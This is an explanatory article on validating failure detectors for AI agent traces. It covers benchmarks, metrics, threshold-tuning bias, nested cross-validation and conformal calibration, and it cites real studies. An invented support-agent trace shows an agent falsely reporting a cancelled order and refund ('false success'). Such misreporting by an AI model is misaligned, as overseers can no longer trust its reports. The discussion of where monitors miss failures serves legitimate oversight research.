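# Held-out validation of AI agent failure detectors built on benchmark traces

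## Failure detectors, agent traces and what a reported score claims

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter, and reading the results. A trace records one agent run step by step, including messages, tool calls, tool results and sometimes the model's internal activations. A failure detector is a rule, a trained model or a prompted language model that scores all or part of a trace for failure. Developers use detectors to find failed runs among thousands that nobody has time to read. Some detectors work while the agent is running. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitoring that follows an agent as it acts, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or passes it to a person.

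Most detectors' published scores come from benchmark-derived traces, which researchers produce by running agents on a public benchmark's tasks. Held-out validation means testing a detector on traces that played no part in building, tuning or selecting it.

### A run that fails without an error

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to cancel order 1182 and refund the gift card used to pay for it. The trace below is invented.

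| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up order 1182 | Two lamps, paid by gift card, status "packed" |
| 2 | Reads the cancellation policy | Packed orders need a shipping hold before a cancellation |
| 3 | Sends a cancellation request without a shipping hold | "Request received" |
| 4 | Emails the customer a confirmation | "Sent" |
| 5 | Writes that the order is cancelled and the refund is on its way | End of run |

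The lamps ship the next morning, even though every tool call returned normally and the closing message is fluent. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, call this a silent failure, meaning that the agent misses the goal but produces no error or crash. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses a narrower term, false success, for runs in which the agent says it completed the task but the state of the environment shows that it did not.

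A detector takes this trace and returns a score, say 0.81, and raises an alert if the score is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the run goes to a reviewer, and with a threshold of 0.90, it passes as a success. Failure attribution instead starts from a run that has already failed and identifies the agent responsible and the step where the run went wrong, which here are the support agent and step 3.

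Benchmarks call that step the decisive step but define it differently. If it is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, it is step 3. Naagarajan and Streif's convention gives step 4, the last tool call, because after step 3 the agent could still have placed a hold and no action had yet put the goal out of reach.

### The main kinds of detector

The simplest failure detectors are hand-written rules. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, part of an open-source platform for coding agents, fires when the same action brings the same result four times, when the same action ends in an error three times, when the agent sends three messages in a row without progress, or when two action-result pairs alternate six times. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection* has a default of three repeats, so an agent that lists the same folder three times to no effect triggers Vstorm's detector but not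 OpenHands'. These detectors need no training, but their patterns and counts can be tuned, and each count is a threshold. OpenHands' detector is on by default, so a user who changes nothing is using thresholds that someone else chose. Neither tool's repetition rules would fire on the lamp order, because the agent repeats no call.

A supervised classifier learns from traces labelled as successes or failures. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) extracted 16 features from each trace, such as token counts, latencies, prompt lengths and the numbers of steps and tools. They trained several models on these features, including XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many small decision trees. Training fits the trees, and a search on separate validation traces picks the settings. The classifier raises an alert when the predicted probability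 of failure passes a cut-off, which most software sets at 0.5 by default.

The meaning of a detector's score depends heavily on where the labels come from. *PrefixGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that learns from final outcomes alone, so it has to work out which early patterns precede failure. *TrajAD* (2026) creates failed examples by deliberately damaging correct runs, so they contain the kinds of damage its builders thought of. Pathak and colleagues label a trace as anomalous if any agent or tool runs more than once in it, and the most important features in their models were counts of tools, steps and agents. A classifier can score well on such data largely by recovering the labelling rule.

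An anomaly detector can do without failed runs. Naagarajan and Streif fit theirs on successful runs only. At each step *t* they read the agent's activations, a list $h_t$ of *d* numbers that the model computes just before it acts. Over the trusted successful runs they take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number, and they score a step by

$$z_t = \|(h_t - \mu)/\sigma\|_2/\sqrt{d},$$

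which is roughly its distance from normal in standard deviations. The run's score is that of its most abnormal step. For the threshold they use a quantile: in the main results they set it so that 10% of the trusted runs lie above it. That choice fixes the expected rate of false alarms and leaves the share of failures caught to fall where it may. The trusted runs serve here as the calibration set, the traces used to choose a threshold or other setting. There are 64 of them, so about six runs decide where the line goes.

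A detector fitted only on successes can still depend on failure labels. Pathak and colleagues also tried SVDD, which draws a tight boundary around normal traces, but they tuned settings on validation traces, and such tuning can use labelled failures.

Prompted language models need the least preparation. The `detect_failures` function of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a model check each span (one recorded operation in a trace) against more than 20 failure categories and attach a confidence to each finding. By default it keeps findings at 0.5 or above, with stricter settings at 0.75 and 0.9. The model itself produces these confidences, and nothing guarantees that 90% of findings at 0.9 are correct. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes a monitor that prompts a model for a probability of failure after every turn and flags a failure at the first turn that reaches the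 threshold. An automatic search chose part of the prompt for each dataset, and the prompt included labelled failures. A prompt can therefore carry information from a dataset, much as trained weights can. Fine-tuning adapts the model further. Naagarajan and Streif cite AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to identify the failing step, which beat larger general models at attribution.

How a detector turns span scores into a trace score also matters. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), a model grades most aspects of a span from 1 to 5 against a pass mark, and by default one failing span fails the whole trace. Such a rule makes false alarms more likely on longer traces. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of sound spans, independently, a trace of 8 sound spans has a 15% chance of a false alarm and a trace of 33 has a 49% chance.

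Whether an alert counts as a false alarm depends on the labels used to score it. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses one set of prompts to extract rules from an agent's instructions and another to check the trace against them. In one airline run, the agent cancelled the two reservations that the customer wanted to cancel, and τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark that grades the final database state and the agent's final communication, gave the run full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, in part because the agent never checked that the cancellations had gone through. An alert on that run would be an error under τ²-bench's labels even though it is correct according to the agent's instructions.

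### TRAIL and Who&When

Two sets of labelled traces appear repeatedly in this literature. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) marks every error found in a trace. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, which labels each failed run with one responsible agent and one step.

| | TRAIL | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 148 | 184 |
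| Tasks | GAIA (research questions that need tools) and SWE-bench Lite (software bugs from GitHub) | GAIA and AssistantBench (slow, realistic web tasks) |
| Source agents | Open Deep Research on o3-mini for GAIA; CodeAct on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for SWE-bench | 126 agent teams generated by the CaptainAgent algorithm, and the hand-built Magentic-One |
| Labels | 841 errors, each with span, category, evidence, description and impact | Responsible agent, decisive step, reason in plain language |
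| Official metrics | Category F1, location accuracy, joint accuracy | Agent-level accuracy; step-level accuracy, exact or within a tolerance |
| Traces with no labelled failure | 4 | 0 |

TRAIL's errors vary in severity. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of them, and a run with a formatting error may still have solved its task. Some errors are partly due to the benchmark's design, because its builders gave the SWE-bench agent output limits and other constraints to induce mistakes. An appendix table lists 118 GAIA and 31 SWE-bench traces, 149 in total, with 835 errors, six fewer than the headline figure. It is therefore safer to count the released files before computing a rate on TRAIL.

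Location accuracy scores the span of an error, category F1 scores its type, and joint accuracy requires both to be right. Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of *predicted* errors that match an annotated error on both span and category. The choice of denominator has a large effect. If the annotators marked six errors and a detector reports only two, both correctly, its joint accuracy is 100% even though it missed four. Dividing by the annotated errors would give 33%.

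The best model in the original paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on SWE-bench. The 11% in the paper's abstract is close to the unweighted average of the two; weighting by the number of traces would give about 15%. Madvil and colleagues have since reported 61.6% and 63.8% for their own framework with GPT-5.4 as the grader, compared with 14.6% and 1.4% for GPT-5.4 reading each trace in one go.

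Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error in Who&When as one whose correction would have made a failed run succeed. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would result from replacing agent *i*'s action at step *t* with a correct one and letting the later steps adjust. The pair (*i*, *t*) is decisive if $Z(\tau)=1$ and $Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0$. If several pairs qualify, the earliest gets the label. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading logs to make these judgements, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before the group discussed them.

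The best methods, all using GPT-4o, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Both figures are averages over two types of system, each tested with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt. Random guessing gets 19.1% of steps right on the generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, and 4.2% on Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130. Its average is therefore 11.6%, only 2.6 percentage points below the best step accuracy. A positional baseline, which names the first, middle or last step without reading the trace, can score higher than random guessing.

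### The metrics on one small table

Take an invented detector and 200 runs, of which 60 failed. Prevalence, the share of runs in a set that failed, is 30%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Run succeeded | 14 | 126 | 140 |

Recall is the share of failed runs that the detector flags, here 48/60, or 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that it flags, 14/140, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real failures, 48/62, or 0.774. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.774 × 0.80 / (0.774 + 0.80), or 0.79.

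Precision and F1 change with prevalence, even for the same detector. On 1,000 runs of which 50 failed, the same detector would flag 40 of the failures and 95 of the 950 successes, so its precision would drop to 0.30 and its F1 to 0.43. The mix of traces in a benchmark can also make F1 uninformative. A detector that flags every trace in TRAIL as faulty has a recall of 1, a precision of 144/148 and an F1 of 0.99. Only four TRAIL traces are clean, so a single false alarm would change the false-positive rate for whole traces by 25 percentage points. Who&When has no clean traces, so this rate can't be calculated there.

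AUROC measures how well a detector ranks runs, without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a random failed run scores above a random successful one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. The 200 runs form 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one failed and one successful run, and if the failed run has the higher score in 7,140 of them, AUROC is 0.85. This helps distinguish a poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. Naagarajan and Streif prompted Mistral-24B to judge their runs, and it labelled 99% of them failures. When they ranked the runs by the probability behind each verdict, AUROC was 0.433, no better than chance, so changing the threshold would not have fixed the judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports a similar weakness in detecting false success, with AUROC no higher than 0.65 on τ²-bench across five judge models and five prompts. Even a high AUROC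 does not show how many false alarms a given threshold will produce.

Overall recall also depends on the mix of failure types in the test set. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a prompted judge caught every case of goal drift but only 18% of cases of context corruption, while the paper's own monitor caught all of the context corruption. The judge's recall would be 0.92 on a test set with nine drifting runs for every corrupted one, and 0.26 if that ratio were reversed.

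With these definitions, a reader can often rebuild a paper's confusion table and check it. Pathak and colleagues report that on their stock-market data XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalies, with a precision of 0.9977 and an accuracy of 0.9803. That means 425 alerts were right and one was wrong. With the 13 misses, that makes 14 errors, which at that accuracy imply about 709 test traces. But the paper puts the dataset at 4,275 traces, and the 15% set aside for testing would then be 641. The stated class counts, 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous, add up to 4,725, and 525 prompts run with three system prompts and three models also give 4,725. Fifteen per cent of 4,725 is 709, so the published total looks like a harmless transposition of two digits. The rebuilt table also gives the false-positive rate, which the paper omits, as about 0.4%, or one in 271 normal traces.

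### Four claims that a score may support

The weakest claim is that the detector fits the traces its builders used to write the rules, train the weights, choose the prompt or set the threshold. They test this by scoring the detector on those same traces. The test is useful because a detector that fails it has a bug or is based on a bad idea. However, the score will tend to be too high, because the builders' choices also fit quirks of those traces.

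A claim about new traces of the same kind needs an in-distribution held-out set, meaning one drawn from the same tasks, agents and labelling process. Pathak and colleagues use the standard split of 70% of traces for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for the final score. This works only if there is no leakage, which occurs when information from the test traces reaches the detector or its settings before the test. Each user prompt in their stock-market data appears in nine traces, and the paper mentions no rule for keeping all nine in the same split. Some of the 98% accuracy may therefore come from test prompts that also appeared in the training data. A small test set also makes the score less precise. With 60 failed runs, a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

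Claiming that a detector works on another benchmark or agent requires external validation, which means freezing the detector and its threshold and running it on traces from another source. This is most convincing when people other than the builders do it. How far the result generalizes depends on what changed between the two sources. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests failure predictors across four language models on the same τ²-bench tasks. AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 on models a predictor had not been built on, and its mean stayed at 0.68 or above in every domain. This is decent evidence that the predictors work on new models, but no evidence that they work in new environments, because the tasks and tools stayed the same. TRAIL and Who&When both draw on GAIA, so when a detector is built on one and tested on the other, the test may include new agents and new labels but some of the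 same questions.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports tests of its monitor on two benchmarks built by others. The monitor caught 51% of failures when the run continued for at least nine steps after the trouble began, and none when it ended within three steps. Of the 771 failures, 7% were in the first group and 61% in the second. This breakdown is more useful than an average because it shows which agents the monitor could suit.

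The strongest claim is that the detector works in deployment. Testing it requires live traffic with failures at their natural prevalence, outcomes established independently of the detector, and a sample of the runs that raised no alert, without which recall can't be estimated. In the example with 1,000 runs, reviewers who read only the alerts would open 135 traces to find 40 failures and would miss the other ten. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures, and a single detector can do both when failures are rare.

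The kinds of failure also shift. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* puts false success at 3% of failures in τ²-bench's telecom domain and at 45% to 48% in its single-control domains, so a detector tuned on one mix may encounter a very different one. Few tests in production have been published. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incident reports from one live agent system that had thousands of tests and hundreds of declarative checks, which are similar to the hand-written rules above. They prevented none of the new kinds of incident but blocked 87% from recurring. The best detector in those eight weeks was a person reading the output. One system over two months is a small sample, but a benchmark score cannot measure this gap between new and repeated failures when the test failures resemble those the builders had already seen.

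## Setting the threshold: why tuning on the scored traces inflates the result

A developer who keeps the test traces out of training can still inflate the result by using them to choose the alert threshold. The detector scores every test run, someone tries a range of thresholds, and the paper reports recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold that worked best. With 20 failed and 20 successful runs, choosing this one number on the test traces raises the balanced accuracy of a detector with no skill from 50% to nearly 60%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that raise no alert.

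### How luck gets into the best threshold

A detector that assigns random scores to four failed runs (F) and four successful ones (S) might rank them F S F F S S F S, from highest score to lowest. Youden's *J* is recall minus the false-positive rate. As the threshold drops past one run at a time, each failed run adds 0.25 to *J* and each successful run subtracts 0.25, so *J* goes 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.

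The true *J* is zero at every threshold, because a detector with random scores flags failures and successes at the same rate. On these eight runs, however, the best threshold falls after the fourth run, where the detector has flagged three of the four failures and one of the four successes. This gives a *J* of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy, (1 + *J*)/2, of 75%.

A different order could give a different best *J*, but never one below zero. *J* is zero when the threshold is above every score, because nothing is flagged, and when it is below every score, because everything is flagged. Sampling error can raise or lower *J* at a fixed threshold, but choosing the threshold with the highest *J* favors errors that raise it. Over all 70 possible orders of four F's and four S's, the best *J* averages 0.33.

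Larger samples have smaller steps, so the random walk strays less far from zero. With $n_1$ failed and $n_0$ successful runs, let $N = n_1 n_0/(n_1+n_0)$. The probability that the best *J* of a useless detector exceeds *h* is approximately $e^{-2Nh^2}$, a standard result for the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two samples. The average of a quantity that is never negative is the area under this curve:

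$$E[J_{\text{best}}] \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-2Nh^2}\,dh = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2N}}.$$

For 20 runs of each kind, *N* is 10 and the formula gives 0.20, or a balanced accuracy of 60%. The approximation is a little high for small samples, and counting every possible order, as with the eight runs above, gives 0.17.

| Failed and successful runs | Best *J*, formula | Best *J*, exact | Balanced accuracy, exact | Best of 20 useless detectors |
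|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 59% | 70% |
| 200 and 200 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 53% | 56% |

The last column covers a developer who tries 20 prompts or feature sets, tunes a threshold for each and reports the best result. Its figures hold if the 20 detectors err independently. Twenty wordings of one prompt would give similar scores, so the inflation from them would fall between the figures in the last two columns.

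*N* is always smaller than the smaller of the two classes, so a corpus with many runs can still have a small effective sample. In one corpus from Naagarajan and Streif, only 21 of 165 runs succeeded, so *N* is 18. A useless detector with a tuned threshold would average about 57% balanced accuracy there. Adding ten thousand more failures would barely lower that figure, because *N* would still be below 21.

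Tuning a threshold cannot raise AUROC, so a tuned balanced accuracy of 60% next to an AUROC of 0.51 should make a reader suspicious. But picking the best of several detectors on the same traces can still inflate AUROC. On 20 failed and 20 successful runs, a random detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of 20 such detectors would have an average AUROC of about 0.67.

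The same argument applies to detectors with real skill. Suppose the measured *J* at each threshold equals the true *J* plus an error that averages zero. On average, the highest measured value is then at least as large as the highest true value. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* gives this proof for the lowest error among many configurations of a model, and warns that the optimism can be significant below a few hundred samples. The threshold that scores highest on the sample is also usually not the one with the highest true *J*, so deployed performance falls below the best the detector could have achieved, while the reported figure lies above that best.

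### How large the bias is in practice

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer than agent researchers, because a blood test or a questionnaire also needs a cut-off. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, warned that cut-offs derived from the study's own data can make a diagnostic test look too accurate. (Sensitivity is recall under another name, and specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.)

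*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect by drawing simulated studies from a large pooled database, choosing the best cut-off for each, and comparing the resulting accuracy with that of a fixed cut-off (a score of 8 or higher) in the full database. Studies of 100 participants overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points at 200 participants, 2.2 at 500 and 1.8 at 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point of the full-database value at every sample size.

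The bias falls almost entirely on sensitivity, probably because people with depression are a minority in such samples. That makes sensitivity noisier than specificity, so picking the best-scoring threshold inflates it more. In agent traces, the rare class is often the successful runs. On a corpus with 144 failures and 21 successes, tuning the threshold should therefore distort the false-positive rate most, making it look too low, and the reviewers' workload depends on that rate.

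The chosen cut-off is also unstable. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate* (2021) drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes from a database of 13,255 people who had taken a questionnaire for postnatal depression, and chose the cut-off that maximised Youden's *J* in each sample. The chosen cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 on a 30-point scale in samples of 100 people, and still ranged from 6 to 16 in samples of 200. Two teams using the same detector on different samples of traces could likewise arrive at very different thresholds.

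Developers also rarely tune only the threshold. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) examines what happens when researchers tune a classifier's other settings. In cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until every part has been tested. This gives a nearly unbiased estimate of error for a fixed training procedure. But many researchers run it for a range of settings, pick the setting with the lowest error, and publish that error.

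Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 random features unrelated to the class, so any classifier's true error was 50%. Shrunken centroids, a method with one setting tuned by cross-validation, had an average estimated error of 37.8%. A support vector machine with two tuned settings averaged 41.7%. A single paper could report an even lower error than these averages, since the estimate for shrunken centroids fell below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets.

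They also explain that if *K* settings are equally good, and their error estimates are independent and each as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the lowest estimate is too low is $1-(1/2)^K$. With five settings, that chance is already 97%.

One response is to look for a better selection criterion. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in the criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. If an estimate is unbiased but noisy, the search can pick settings that scored well by chance. They demonstrated this on 1,000 datasets, using an optimiser to adjust a classifier's settings to reduce the cross-validated error on 64 samples. The cross-validated error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the optimiser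 fitted the settings to accidents of the sample. Cawley and Talbot found that the effect was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. If five failure detectors are each tuned with a different amount of effort, their ranking may therefore reflect the tuning effort rather than the quality of the detectors.

The inflation also depends on how many candidates are compared. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* compared 124 classifier variants and concluded that reporting only the best result makes performance look considerably better than it is. Naagarajan and Streif choose among only three positional baselines for attribution. They pick the best rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over 2,000 such splits. This removes a selection bias that averages 0.008 across 13 sets of traces. Choosing from a short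 list of simple rules does little harm, but splitting the runs takes almost no effort and means readers don't have to wonder whether selection inflated the result.

### Optimism in the reference itself

The clearest direct evidence from agent traces concerns a bias closely related to threshold bias. Naagarajan and Streif's detector measures how far a run lies from a reference built on successful runs. On the corpus of 165 runs, they built that reference from all 21 successes and scored all 165 runs against it, including those 21. Using the same runs and method, they also scored each success against a reference built from the other 20, a procedure called leave-one-out.

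| Signal | AUROC, successes inside their own reference | AUROC, leave-one-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's internal activations | 0.842 | 0.781 | 0.061 |
| Text embedding of the transcript | 0.857 | 0.805 | 0.052 |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The score here is the distance between a run's embedding and the average embedding of the 21 successful runs. Each successful run makes up one twenty-first of that average and pulls the average towards its own embedding, while failed runs are left out. The successful runs therefore score closer to the average than new successes would, which widens the gap between successful and failed runs.

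An idealised case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each run has one step and each activation follows a normal distribution. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from 21 successes, the squared standardised distances of those same successes from the mean average 20/21, or 0.95. For a 22nd success, drawn from the same distribution but not used in the calculation, the average is (22/21) × (20/18), or 1.16. It is also 1.16 for a failed run whose activations were unaffected by the failure. The detector's score averages over 4,096 activations. If those were independent, averaging would remove almost all the chance variation, and the score would separate the 21 successes from the failures nearly perfectly even if the activations contained no information about failure. Real activations are strongly correlated, so the effect is smaller.

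This comparison uses no threshold, so the bias is in the scores themselves. It therefore affects AUROC, which threshold tuning does not, and setting the threshold on held-out traces cannot remove it. Fitting the reference and setting the threshold on the same successes causes both problems. Those runs score too low, so the threshold is also too low, and new successes will cross it more often than planned.

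Naagarajan and Streif use leave-one-out in their main results and explain the gap in a footnote, but they use the higher figures elsewhere in the paper, which affects at least one comparison. They report that a supervised probe, a classifier trained on the activations with success labels, scores below their unsupervised distance, with an AUROC of 0.793 against 0.842. The probe's figure comes from cross-validation, in which every run is scored by a model that did not train on it, while the distance's figure comes from scoring successful runs against a reference set that includes them. The distance's leave-one-out value is 0.781, slightly below the probe's, and with a standard deviation of 0.028 across repeats the two are indistinguishable.

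In the same paper, the researchers decided in advance to give each run the score of its most abnormal step. This rule was best, or tied for best, on only 3 of 13 datasets. On one set of arithmetic problems, it gives the activations an AUROC of 0.631, against 0.669 for the text embedding, and scoring the last step instead would have produced a tie. The researchers kept the original rule, reasoning that choosing another after seeing which one repairs a bad result would not be a clean measurement.

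### Separate sets and nested cross-validation

If there are enough traces, the remedy is to use separate data for each decision. *PrefixGuard* assigns 70% of each benchmark's traces to training and 10% each to calibration, validation and testing. It fits the monitor on the training traces and uses the validation traces to choose which saved version to keep. It then freezes the monitor before setting the alert threshold on the calibration traces, and uses the test traces only for the final score.

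Even with a careful split, the calibration traces can be used for more than setting the threshold. *PrefixGuard* also builds a simplified version of its monitor, a finite-state machine in which each state has a risk of failure. It uses the calibration traces both to estimate those risks and to choose which states raise an alert. The calibration set is therefore partly a training set for the simplified monitor, whose alerts may be more accurate on those traces than on new ones. The test set still gives a fair measurement because it is used for neither step.

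A corpus with 21 successes cannot be split into four useful parts. Nested cross-validation tests the failure detector on every trace, but never uses a trace to make decisions that affect that trace's own score.

1. Divide the traces into five outer parts with similar proportions of failures, keeping related traces in the same part.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, carry out the whole development procedure, including the choice of features, prompt and settings. Make these choices with a second, inner round of cross-validation, and use its out-of-sample scores to set the threshold.
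3. Freeze the result, run it on the part set aside, and record the four counts of the confusion table.
4. Repeat for the other four parts and add up the counts.
5. Build the detector for deployment by running the same procedure on all the traces.

The five rounds may produce different prompts and thresholds, so their combined score describes the development procedure rather than any single detector. Alerts can be added up across rounds, but pooling raw scores to compute one AUROC can be misleading, because a score of 0.7 may mean different things in detectors with different settings. Computing AUROC within each part and averaging the results avoids this problem.

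In Varma and Simon's data without signal, the nested procedure gave an average error of 54.2%, against the true 50%. On data with a real difference between the classes, it gave 35.3% against 32.0%. They attribute the slight pessimism to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain the second result, but a smaller training set doesn't raise the true error on data without signal. The more likely cause there is that their outer loop left out one sample at a time. With 20 samples in each class, removing one leaves its class in the minority, which can bias the classifier towards the other class and so towards the wrong answer for the removed sample. Keeping the class proportions balanced across the outer parts reduces the problem.

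*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the idea, which is older than its name, to the statistician Stone, who distinguished between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one.

A common objection is the amount of computation, since five outer parts, five inner parts and 20 settings require 500 training runs before the final fits. Prompted judges mostly avoid this problem. A fixed prompt gives a trace the same score whichever part the trace is in, so a developer can run 20 prompts over every trace once, store the scores, and repeat only the selection. A more serious limit is that a computer must be able to rerun the procedure. If a person reads failed traces from all five parts and then writes a prompt, what they learned affects every round however the loops are arranged, so the detector has to be tested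 on new traces.

### Thresholds from successful runs

Searching for the best *J* gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate measured on the sample. Searching for the best F1 can be worse. On the corpus with 144 failures and 21 successes, flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.93, higher than any of the nine operating points that Naagarajan and Streif list for their detectors. Instead of searching, a developer who knows how many false alarms the reviewers can handle can choose a false-positive rate and set the threshold from the scores of successful runs.

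Split conformal prediction is a version of this with a proof. "Split" means that the calibration runs are separate from the runs used to build the detector.

1. Freeze the detector.
2. Score *n* successful runs that it has never seen.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores as the threshold, and flag any new run that scores above it.

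With 21 successful runs and α at 10%, *k* is 20, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new successful run is no different in kind from the 21, it is equally likely to take any of the 22 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places trigger an alert, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/22, or 9.1%. This bound holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, even a worthless one, because it doesn't depend on recall.

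*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the method to language models that screen emails and other text. It contrasts the method with tuning a cut-off on validation data, which can overfit and leave the false-positive rate in deployment far from its target. In its example, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% still sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts.

The "+1" in the formula matters on small sets. Naagarajan and Streif omit it and set their threshold at the plain 90% quantile of the trusted scores. Their published precision and recall for the corpus of 165 runs imply that two of the 21 successes lie above the threshold. This 9.5% is close to a 10% false-positive rate only because the threshold was set on the same 21 scores. A new success could rank in any of 22 places among those scores, and three of those places are above the threshold, so the expected rate is 3/22, or 13.6%,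 even if the scores are free of the optimism described earlier. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that their combined detector would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail. At a false-positive rate of 13.6%, it would be 0.20. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures in robots, also uses the uncorrected quantile but says the resulting error level should be treated as approximate.

A small calibration set also limits how low α can be. The formula needs at least 1/α − 1 successful runs, which is 9 for a 10% target, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With few runs above that minimum, a single unusual run can set the threshold. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), another study of robot failures, used 20 successful runs and a 5% target, which makes the threshold the highest of the 20 scores. *VLA-FAIL* reports that one outlier could raise the threshold enough to cut recall sharply on some tasks, and it treats its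 fixed-threshold results as less reliable for comparing methods than its threshold-free ones.

A monitor that checks a run at every step has more chances to raise a false alarm the longer the run lasts. The false-alarm target should therefore apply to whole runs, which can be done by calibrating on each run's highest score. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for its robot monitor. Some other robot monitors use a threshold that changes over time, which suits tasks that follow a regular schedule. *VLA-FAIL* rejects such thresholds for runs of varying length, and agent traces nearly always vary in length.

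Thresholds are also hard to set for prompted judges because many runs share a score. *ConformalGuard* found that Claude returned only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10. Moving the threshold from one value to the next can change the false-positive rate a lot, and there may be no threshold that gives a rate near the target. Naagarajan and Streif asked a judge for a failure score from 0 to 100, and it answered 100 on 640 of their 660 runs, including all 64 successes, so any threshold gives a false-positive rate of either 0% or 100%. Using the model's probability for its verdict as the score instead produced 642 distinct values, which makes it possible to set a threshold, though perhaps not a useful one.

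The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration runs and the new successful run could swap places without changing the probabilities. Random selection from one pool of fresh successes satisfies this assumption. Successes that helped to fit the detector violate it because their scores are too low. Successes picked because they were easy to verify also violate it if live traffic contains harder ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrated a robot monitor on successes from familiar tasks, applied it to unfamiliar ones, and stated that the assumption then holds only approximately. The assumption can fail completely when the monitored agent is new.

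A score can separate two groups for reasons unrelated to its purpose. ICLR Blogposts' *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper* tested a method for telling whether a text had been in a language model's training data. Neither of the two sets of texts it compared had been used in training, so there was nothing to detect. AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.69 on three models, probably because the sets differed in date or source. The same could happen to a failure detector if the successful traces came from one month's runs and the failed traces from another's.

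### How far the false-positive rate can still stray

The "at most 10%" limit applies to the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. *PrefixGuard*, which uses split conformal thresholds with a 10% target, notes that the method limits the rate only in expectation. A developer has one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may produce a false-alarm rate above 10%.

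If scores are continuous and runs are independent, setting the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of *n* scores from successful runs gives a true false-positive rate that exactly follows a Beta(*n* + 1 − *k*, *k*) distribution. With 21 successful runs and the second-highest score as the threshold, the distribution is Beta(2, 20). The false-positive rate then averages 9.1%, but it exceeds the 10% target in 36% of cases and exceeds about 21% in 5% of cases. The table applies the same calculation to larger sets, always with a 10% target.

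| Successful calibration runs | Number scoring above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Rate exceeded one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 9.1% | 21% |
| 64 | 5 | 9.2% | 16% |
| 200 | 19 | 10.0% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 10.0% | 12% |

If a detector has a recall of 0.63 and 5% of runs in deployment fail, an increase in the false-positive rate from 9.1% to 21% lowers precision from 0.27 to 0.14 and more than doubles the number of successful runs flagged as failures.

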